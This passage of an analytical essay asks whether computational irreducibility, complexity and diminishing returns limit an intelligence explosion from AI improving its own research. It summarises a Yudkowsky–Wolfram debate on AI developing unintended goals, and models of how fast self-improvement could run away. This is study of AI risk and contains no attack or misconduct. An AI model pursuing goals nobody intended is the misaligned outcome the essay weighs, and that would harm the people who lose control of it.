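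AI forecasts now stay useful somewhat longer, as Casado's test requires, but they are still limited to a few weeks. In 2025, Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead GraphCast could forecast with better starting data. They used the weather that actually followed to work out the starting state that would have given the best forecast. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could do this for a real forecast, because the later weather isn't known yet. When they gave the improved starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent, so much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

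AI models may also be poorly suited to testing Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based model. A model that leaves out the effects of tiny disturbances can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

The weather models show that good forecasts need far less computation than simulating the physics took. They save computation partly by coarse-graining, since forecasts don't need to predict each gust. They don't show that there is a shortcut for computing the atmosphere in full detail.

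### Protein structures

Labenz's example of a learned shortcut was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Simulating the fold atom by atom avoids trying every shape but is extremely slow for most proteins.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding process. It learned from about 170,000 structures determined in the laboratory. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 competition on unpublished structures, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about the width of one atom. DeepMind and its partners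 have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold is a better example of a shortcut than the weather models because it skips the intermediate steps. However, natural proteins are a favorable case because evolution has selected for chains that fold reliably, while a random chain might have no stable shape. AlphaFold also doesn't predict the path by which a protein folds, and it is less reliable for proteins that keep changing shape. Its success with natural proteins, which are the ones biologists mostly care about, therefore doesn't refute irreducibility for arbitrary chains.

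Casado expected shortcuts like these in specialized fields, but he thinks machines can't form the concepts in the first place. People looked at an untidy world and invented the idea of a rock, he says, and language models only learned how people use the word. Weather and protein models learn mostly from measurements rather than descriptions in words, but people still chose what to measure and what the models should predict.

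### Acting without a long forecast

Labenz mainly replied that acting well doesn't require simulating everything. People look at their surroundings, consider their goals and choose a next step, and how well they do over a lifetime depends on the quality of those steps. An AI that chose better steps would be more effective than people, even if it couldn't predict anything computationally irreducible. Casado answered that if an action involves the physical world, the AI "has to simulate the physical world", including what happens when somebody throws a rock at it.

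Wolfram, who popularized irreducibility, describes brains much as Labenz does. In an *Into the Impossible* interview titled *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, he says that a brain reduces signals from millions of sensors to a decision about what to do next, roughly ten times a second. He suspects this began when early animals had to choose whether to go left or right.

Thrown objects are a good test of Casado's claim, since he points out that people built early computers to calculate the paths of shells. A gunner needs that calculation because he can't steer a shell after firing it. A baseball fielder can keep adjusting. Ignoring air resistance, suppose that a ball moves toward the fielder at horizontal speed u and lands after time T. At time t its height is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has to travel a horizontal distance of u(T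 − t). A fielder standing where it will land sees it at an angle of elevation whose tangent is the height divided by the distance:

tangent = gt/(2u)

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate if the fielder is in the right place. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind him and he should run back. If it slows down, he should run forward. He doesn't need to know g, u or T. McLeod and Dienes filmed fielders in the 1990s and found that their running kept the rate nearly constant.

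Feedback control means measuring the error, correcting it and measuring again. Suppose a machine's deviation from its course doubles every second. Without correction, a deviation of one millimeter grows to about a meter in 10 seconds and a kilometer in 20. If a controller measures the deviation to within a millimeter every second and cancels what it measures, the deviation never gets much above two millimeters. Control theorists have proved that keeping such a system stable takes only slightly more than one bit of new information per second. The number of measurements and corrections grows in proportion to time, whereas the accuracy needed for a forecast grows exponentially with its length.

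Feedback works only if the controller can measure quickly and push hard enough. With a ten-second delay, the machine in this example would already be a meter off course. Forecasters can correct their models with new observations every few hours, but they can't change the weather. Casado is also right that many actions require some prediction. A car has to estimate where a pedestrian will be, but only a few seconds ahead, and then revise the estimate as she moves. Wolfram said in May 2026 that a self-driving car was now his main car and that he was happy to let it drive in almost all circumstances, though he still reports its bugs.

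People catch balls and cross busy streets without solving the equations of motion, so acting in the world doesn't require simulating it, and Casado's claim is too strong if taken literally. An AI can also do calculations outside its neural network. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) notes that language models, like people, can't run code on their own but can use a program that does. An AI doing engineering can therefore use the same simulation software as a human engineer.

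Casado said that language models would be good at some familiar tasks that don't involve the physical world, but had shown no sign of being good at new ones. The 3SUM algorithm that Claude discovered in 2026 is a clear counterexample.

A software loop depends even less on long simulations of the physical world, but it has to predict which training methods will work. Training is hard to predict in detail. Two runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, though their overall error is usually almost the same. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Such forecasts let developers reject many bad ideas without a full training run, although a method that works well in small models sometimes fails in large ones.

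Near the end of this part of the interview, Casado made a better point about loops, which doesn't depend on physics. He complained that people draw a box with an arrow leading back into it and call it a virtuous cycle without asking whether the returns diminish.

### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on what can be foreseen

Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed AI risk in November 2024. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence because it is hard to give it the right goals and because it may develop goals that nobody intended. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would develop the kind of goal-directed behavior that Yudkowsky fears. They discussed irreducibility early on as a limit on intelligence, and returned to it when they considered how far anyone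 can predict an AI.

Wolfram held that intelligence can't overcome irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he derives this from his principle of computational equivalence, which he applies to people and AIs alike. The limit therefore doesn't imply that AI must stay below human ability. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram said in the discussion that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he was, and that he regarded the universe as smarter too.

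Yudkowsky has long distinguished between predicting what an intelligent system will do and predicting what it will achieve. In a 2008 essay he used the example of Garry Kasparov, until recently the world's top chess player. An amateur can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky's preferred comparison for advanced AI also involves a predictable outcome. MIRI (2025) reports that he objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would call an asteroid on a straight course for Earth "asteroid risk".

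This kind of prediction is possible even in irreducible systems, because an outcome can be certain when the path to it is unpredictable. In his July 2026 essay on software bugs, Wolfram looks for cellular automata that double their input, turning a block of n colored cells into one of 2n. One of them produces a complicated pattern inside a white border, and the time it takes to settle varies irregularly with n. But the border can only stay where it is or move inward, and the pattern inside can never die out by itself. From this Wolfram shows that the automaton always settles and always doubles its input.

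But whether we can predict an AI's success from its ability depends on how well we know its goal. We know that Kasparov wants to win at chess, but if training produces goals nobody intended, an observer may be able to predict that the system will be effective at pursuing its goal without knowing what that goal is. Yudkowsky thinks almost any such goal would be deadly in a powerful enough system. Wolfram didn't share that intuition, and we can't tell from irreducibility which of them is right.

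Wolfram makes his strongest case for expecting surprises in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, which describes a tiny Turing machine that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. He thinks trained neural networks are full of similar bugs, because training assembles "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to meet its objectives. On this view, one can never be sure what a network will do, just as with a trained wild animal.

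A proof that a program's answers will be right doesn't necessarily reveal what those answers are. For example, a proof can establish that a sorting program will put any list in the right order. This fully determines the output, but people still have to run the program to get the sorted list. Wolfram therefore goes too far when he argues that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing significant computation because nobody would need to run a program whose behavior they could completely foresee.

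In Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA January 9 2026 Transcript* (2026), a listener asks about the technological singularity. Wolfram takes this to mean that discovery becomes infinitely fast, and says it will never happen. He argues that irreducibility guarantees an endless chain of discoveries, so no master discovery can contain all the others, and an AI can't "spin itself up to infinite speed" by figuring itself out.

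This rules out only infinite speed, which an intelligence explosion doesn't need. An endless supply of discoveries slightly strengthens the case for an explosion, because the self-improvement loop can't run out of things to find. Wolfram adds that people may not care about most of these discoveries, such as the countless possible theorems of mathematics.

In May 2026 he said that scientists can already replace some physical experiments with simulations, but that for other systems a computer is hopelessly inefficient compared with real molecules. If so, an AI working to improve batteries or drugs will often have to wait for laboratory results. This supports premise 4 of the complexity argument, at least for fields where nobody finds a shortcut like AlphaFold.

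### Possibilities that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made the more radical argument that an algorithm cannot deal with the living world at all. Their argument is based on affordances, the opportunities for action that something offers to a particular creature. For example, a branch can be a perch for a bird and a weapon for an ape.

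Kauffman's favorite example is a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He argues that nobody can list all its possible uses, because they depend on what else is available and what somebody wants to do. New uses also create new opportunities, so the list would change as people worked through it. Evolution works this way too. The swim bladders of fish, which control buoyancy, probably evolved from lungs, and Kauffman thinks no one could have stated this function in advance.

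Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman then argue that an algorithm can't discover affordances, because it can work only with the categories its designers gave it and whatever follows from them. Organisms can, in their view, because they have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals of their own and makes some features of the world matter to them. The three conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible within the current algorithmic approach.

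The argument's weak point is its inference that no algorithm can find a new use for an object because nobody can list all the uses. Nobody can finish listing the whole numbers either, but a short program can add any two of them. Similarly, a system that represents objects by weight, shape and hardness can judge a use that isn't on any list. In 2023 Koivisto and Grassini asked chatbots and 256 people for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers were at least as good. Some of the chatbots' ideas may have come from their training text, so the test doesn't prove that they discovered anything.

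An older experiment avoids this problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm tried random variations on real hardware and kept those whose output came closest to the target. One successful circuit was a radio rather than an oscillator. It used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. Because the algorithm tested its designs physically, it could find this use of the board without anyone having listed it in advance.

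Bird and Layzell still supplied the goal, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could fairly say that this limits the system's autonomy. But a self-improving system can make a lot of progress toward a goal that people have given it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument limits algorithms but not people only because they assume that organisms do something no algorithm can imitate. If a computer could in principle simulate an organism, an algorithm could discover whatever affordances the organism does.

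### Minds as systems that mathematics can't capture

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a similar conclusion from physics and mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that anything that runs on a computer has to be a mathematical model, so a machine that matched human intelligence would need a model of the human mind, or of something equivalent. But minds are complex systems, whose elements and interactions keep changing and whose behavior depends on context. Past data are not a representative sample of what such a system will do next, so they conclude that no model can capture it well enough and that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

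Conversation is one of their main examples. What someone means depends on the setting, the speakers' histories and intentions, and everything said so far, and each remark changes the context for the next. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines would never master open-ended conversation. In 2025 Jones and Bergen had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI, and guess which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A five-minute test doesn't show mastery of open-ended conversation, but the models had learned to converse without anyone first writing a mathematical theory of conversation.

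This result also undermines their premise that a machine has to model the mind. A neural network is a mathematical function, but it doesn't have to model a brain accurately to do what a brain does, just as an airplane doesn't have to model a bird accurately to fly. People manage with poor models too. They talk to strangers whose next sentence they couldn't calculate, and they ask when they misunderstand something. Landgrebe and Smith attribute such skills to evolved bodies and brains rather than to models. That explains why people are exempt from their argument, but it doesn't show that training can't produce comparable skills in a machine.

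Critics also dispute how exact a simulated brain would need to be. It might reproduce what matters about the neurons without including every atom. Chaos gives another reason to doubt that exactness is needed. A simulated atmosphere stops matching the real one after a few weeks, but it still produces realistic storms and seasons, which is why climate models are useful. A simulated brain could likewise stop matching the person it was based on and still think.

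Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about minds, an AI could keep improving its own code, because speeding up a training run doesn't require a model of human society. Their argument is stronger for an AI that tries to plan an economy or predict a revolution, where people change their behavior in response to the plan and past data may be a poor guide.

### Views from the Santa Fe Institute

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute hold different views on AI, and some of their arguments favor learned shortcuts. The physicist and computer scientist Cristopher Moore, whose work on coarse-graining came up earlier, argues in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Day AI Solves My Puzzles Is The Day I Worry* (2025) that today's AI models work so well because the real world isn't random.

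Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, and its president, David Krakauer, are more skeptical of today's models. In a 2023 paper on whether language models understand language, they cited a survey in which researchers in the field split almost evenly on the question. They suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding, and people and language models may be good at different things.

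They developed the criticism in a 2025 paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, David's brother, which distinguishes having many capabilities from being intelligent. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" by finding a compact description that makes many problems easy to solve. By that standard, a system that gains new abilities only by adding more data and weights has not shown much intelligence. This is close to a demand for good coarse-graining, and it is a useful warning against treating a long list of skills as proof of understanding. But the criticism concerns what current models have achieved and doesn't set a limit on how much a system could learn to do with less. A software loop that kept finding more efficient methods would be making progress by the paper's standard.

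Mitchell comes closest to a general objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She doubts that intelligence can be separated from bodies, emotions and culture and then increased without limit, as some accounts of superintelligence assume. If she is right, an AI that became much better at writing code might not become better at everything else. However, her reasons come mainly from psychology and the history of AI, and neither this paper nor her papers with Krakauer derive a limit on self-improvement from complex systems theory.

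Krakauer worries that AI will mostly weaken its users' own skills. He distinguishes tools such as the abacus, which leave people better at arithmetic even after they put the tool away, from tools such as satellite navigation, which can leave them worse at finding their own way.

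## When diminishing returns stop the loop and when they do not

Martin Casado complained that people draw feedback loops without asking whether the returns diminish. Economists who study self-improving AI do consider this, and they generally accept that each improvement is harder to find than the last. They disagree about premise 3 of the complexity argument, that the resources needed for improvements grow faster than the improved system's ability to supply them.

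### A model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Two equations then describe the loop:

S = E^r

effort per month ∝ S

The returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles each time E doubles. The second equation holds if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, because software that is twice as good then does twice as much research per month.

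To double S, the AI has to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
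|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 0.72 times | 3.4 months |

In every row, each doubling takes more effort than the last, even where the loop accelerates, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to show that the loop fades. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research probably are getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it matters how much harder they are getting. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames the question as whether doubling the research effort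 on algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles their quality.

A loop that fades can still produce large gains first. Suppose r is only 0.5, total effort has been tripling every year, and full automation suddenly makes research 100 times faster. In this model, the software becomes about 56 times better in the first year and then only about twice as good again in the second. A research speedup of that size is not absurd. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

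The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. AI does all the research, so no task has to wait for a person. Twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, although in practice they may duplicate each other's work. Experiments never run short of chips, and improvements take effect immediately. A single number S covers both cheaper AI and smarter AI, which may not be interchangeable. The model also assumes that r stays constant and S has no ceiling. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible, accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

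### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts r above 1. A later Forethought simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

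Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values at which the loop fades.

Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of these estimates that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. With the same r, about 1.39, the simpler model above gives 82 percent and nearly two years. The results differ because Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the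 pace, because researchers get in each other's way.

The result also depends heavily on the measure of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates from a 1.5-fold improvement per year, for the initial training of small models, to a tenfold improvement per year, for all the software together. If research effort triples every year, the first implies an r of about 0.4 and the second about 2.1. The paper uses a threefold improvement, which gives an r of exactly 1.

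Some problems would remain even with better statistics. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighboring fields and captures little of the work at companies that no longer publish. The estimates also concern the computing needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to use one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, which could make them too low.

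The most serious problem with these estimates of r probably makes them too high. Developers were rapidly adding chips throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only in large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large runs a lot but small runs only a little. If half of the measured doublings depended on growing training runs, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 once the stock of chips stopped growing. Each doubling would then take 1.6 times as long as the last.

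### When experiments need chips

AI researchers learn what works largely by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments. In a software loop, the amount of AI labor grows with S, but the number of chips available for experiments does not.

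Whether this stops the loop depends on how well labor can substitute for computing. Extra researchers might design more informative experiments, or reject bad ideas without testing them. Let L be labor and C the computing for experiments, each equal to 1 at the start. If labor is a poor substitute, effort might follow

effort = 2LC / (L + C).

With C fixed, ten times as much labor raises effort only 1.8-fold, and a million times as much raises it just under twofold. Each further doubling of S then takes nearly 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so the loop slows whatever the value of r.

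Economists often use a milder version in which effort grows as a power p of labor. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only if r × p is above 1. Under standard assumptions, p equals labor's share of total spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If p is a third, doubling the labor raises effort by only 26 percent, and r has to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate.

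More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Halving the computing needed for a training run of a given quality doubles the number of runs they can carry out. This removes the bottleneck if useful experiments can stay small, but it doesn't help if they have to keep pace with the most advanced models, because the software increases the computing those models demand as fast as it reduces the computing needed for a given experiment.

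Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both assumptions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted computing power directly, labor substituted for it easily. When they instead counted how many experiments near the scale of the leading models it could run, labor hardly substituted at all, and a software explosion looked impossible. Four companies are too few to tell which assumption is right. OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's error from much smaller models suggests that small experiments can be informative, but small experiments would have understated the value of the transformer.

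Companies could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

A company can also escape the bottleneck by getting more chips, although the loop is then no longer purely software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes wider loops in which AI also improves chip designs and the factories that make the chips. These loops could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so, but each cycle takes longer.

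### How strong the loop is today

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so estimates of r alone cannot show whether today's loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research effort, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as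 productive. That would be a gain of about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. The loop would therefore need to be at least 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.3 times as productive and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then raise productivity by about 15 percent, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

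Ramez Naam was more pessimistic in September 2026, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He calls the calibration tentative and says he could be wrong.

His range is plausible, but it depends on a number that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength a second way, from the share of research spending that goes into running AI researchers. With their figures, the strength is between one and two times that share. A share of 10 percent gives a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which is five to ten times too weak for the loop to sustain itself, as in Naam's estimate. At 50 percent, the strength is between about 0.5 and 1, close to self-sustaining at the upper end. The share may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for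 internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Naam's evidence from OpenAI has a similar limitation. Its models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, so the company was far from full automation. That is a good reason to doubt that the loop runs by itself today, but it is weak evidence about r after automation. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The small increase in experiments may understate the return on AI thinking. If chips limit the number of experiments, much of the benefit would have to come from choosing better ones, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

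The follow-up essay's main argument is about running many AI agents in parallel. Naam reports that in the clearest experiments, the difficulty of the problems a team can solve grows at best logarithmically with its size, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same small improvement or less. If research effort grew only as the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, the loop would slow down at any constant r. This is a fair criticism of Chan and colleagues' assumption that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. But many agents on one hard problem are a poor model of a research laboratory, where people work on hundreds of problems at once, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. Better software can also make each researcher faster or smarter instead of adding copies.

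Smith, who published both essays on his blog, thinks the case rests on many assumptions and calls himself agnostic. He also reports a counterargument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models suddenly became excellent, because both allow quick checks and reward persistence. Patel expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, since it works about ten times faster and around the clock. This is a prediction about how strong the loop will become, so Naam could still be right about today. Patel's figure also covers only labor, so chips could still hold the researchers back.

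### Generation time

In the model at the start of this section, if r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes infinitely good in finite time, because the endless series of doublings takes 1 month, 0.89 months, 0.79 months and so on, which adds up to about 9.2 months. Nobody expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord traces the problem to the assumption that improvements take effect continuously.

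Real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If each step takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain after a year is finite, no matter how fast the gains grow from one step to the next.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the times taken by infinitely many generations add up to a finite period and the gains add up to infinity. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current level of capability. The gains are enormous, but capability is finite at every date because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability, growth reaches infinity in about a century.

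Generation times are unlikely to approach zero, since the largest training runs take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model without retraining it from scratch, or by training more efficiently, but some delay will remain. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time stops falling, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until it levels off at some ceiling.

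Even with a generation time of three months, a loop that made its software twice as good on every trip would make it a million times better in five years. Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speedup, without an explosion, would fit ten years of progress into each year.

His analysis also limits what we can conclude from an estimate of r. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on all future returns, and we can measure returns only over the range AI has already covered. Whether a measured r is above or below 1 is therefore some evidence for or against an explosion, but near 1 the measurements are too noisy to show which side r is on.

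### Chollet, Thorstad and Lambert

Some skeptics argue from the history of science rather than a model. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet points out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better research tools. The number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear. If so, each doubling of scientific knowledge takes exponentially more effort, and r falls toward zero. Chollet blames bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of coordinating researchers and keeping up with their results.

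But whether progress is linear depends on how one measures it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed scale for the importance of scientific discoveries, so Chollet's straight line could be a curve on another reasonable scale.

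Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that scientists' brains had stayed the same while their tools improved, so science was never a loop in which the researchers got smarter. That difference matters only if smarter researchers can do things that a larger number of researchers can't. Chan and colleagues think they might, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

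Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and most people with exceptionally high IQs never make a great discovery. Yudkowsky answered that humans and chimpanzees share a planet and have similar brains, but only humans went to the Moon. Chollet's point is a good reason to doubt that a smarter AI would succeed at everything, but it is a weaker objection to a software loop, which runs in a data center full of the tools it needs.

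The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), and one of his main examples is Moore's law. Around 2014, it took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. With r that high, progress in chips would become explosive if better chips could do the research and nothing else held it up, even though Moore's law is economists' best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The figure doesn't carry over directly to AI software, because the research effort included equipment as well as labor, and chipmakers had to build new factories.

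Thorstad's second argument is that exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and some other tasks. This again depends partly on the scale used to measure the gains. The simple model also doesn't require AI to become smarter, because cheaper copies of an equally good researcher are enough. That answer is weaker if copies add as little as Naam believes, because adding copies would then bring diminishing returns too.

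Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. For software to become 1,000 times better in an accelerating loop, r has to stay above 1 for about ten doublings. Past data can show only that r was above 1 for the doublings that have already happened. He also argues that a single bottleneck can halt a process even if most of it accelerates, as happens in the model where labor and computing substitute poorly for each other.

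Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to take over much of AI development without an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, and that adding computing power and agents brings more and more loss and repetition. He still expects socially destabilizing changes in the next few years, but cites Allen and Greaves's complexity brake as a reason they won't accelerate out of control.

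A constant loss would not have this effect. If half of all AI research were wasted, every doubling would take twice as long, but the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings would stay the same. Lambert's argument requires the wasted share to grow as the system grows. He claims that it does, and Naam's evidence on teams of agents supports this, but nobody has measured the waste across a whole company. The best counterevidence so far is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before late 2025. Critics quoted in Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) object that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster.

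### What complexity does to r

Computational irreducibility has the least effect on r. If having to run each new system doubles the time every test takes, the loop runs at half the speed, but r doesn't change. It would fall only if later improvements needed longer and longer tests. Irreducibility is more likely to set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem prevents infinite growth but not rapid growth.

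Rugged landscapes can greatly lower r. In McNerney and colleagues' model of random search, r equals 1/(γd*), where d* is the number of parts that change together at the bottleneck and γ measures how rare good versions of a part are. γd* is typically 3, which makes r a third, though nobody knows d* for AI research. If γ is 1, random search cannot give an r above 1, because every change affects at least one part. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all above 1, so if those estimates are right, either good versions are more common than a γ of 1 implies or human researchers do better than random search.

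Ruggedness can also make r vary. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected long stretches of easy improvements followed by hard ones, so that progress would come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. For example, if the low-level code already uses 50 percent of what the chips can do, AI can at most double its efficiency. Once AI has made those gains, progress stalls unless it learns to improve the other parts.

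In the simple model of rare research problems with fat tails, r equals *a*, or twice *a* if skills combine in pairs. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail, so r depends on both the tail and how skills combine. The record law for blind tries is even less favorable, because r keeps falling toward zero if all the gains are the same size.

None of these arguments determines the value of r, and a skeptic can't subtract their effects from the historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which already include them. AI researchers were waiting for slow training runs, changing parts that depended on each other and dealing with strange errors while their field produced the data. These difficulties would bring r below 1 only if they got worse from here, for instance because AI systems become more tangled as they grow or because the last problems left are the least like earlier ones.

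## What AI systems that improve code and AI research have shown

The historical estimates of the returns parameter come from years when people did nearly all the AI research. Since 2025, AI systems have done a growing share, and several groups have published results. The easiest to interpret come from closed loops on code, in which a program proposes a change, a test scores it and the program tries again without human help.

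### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, the evaluator scores these, and the cycle repeats. The model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are more likely to help than random ones.

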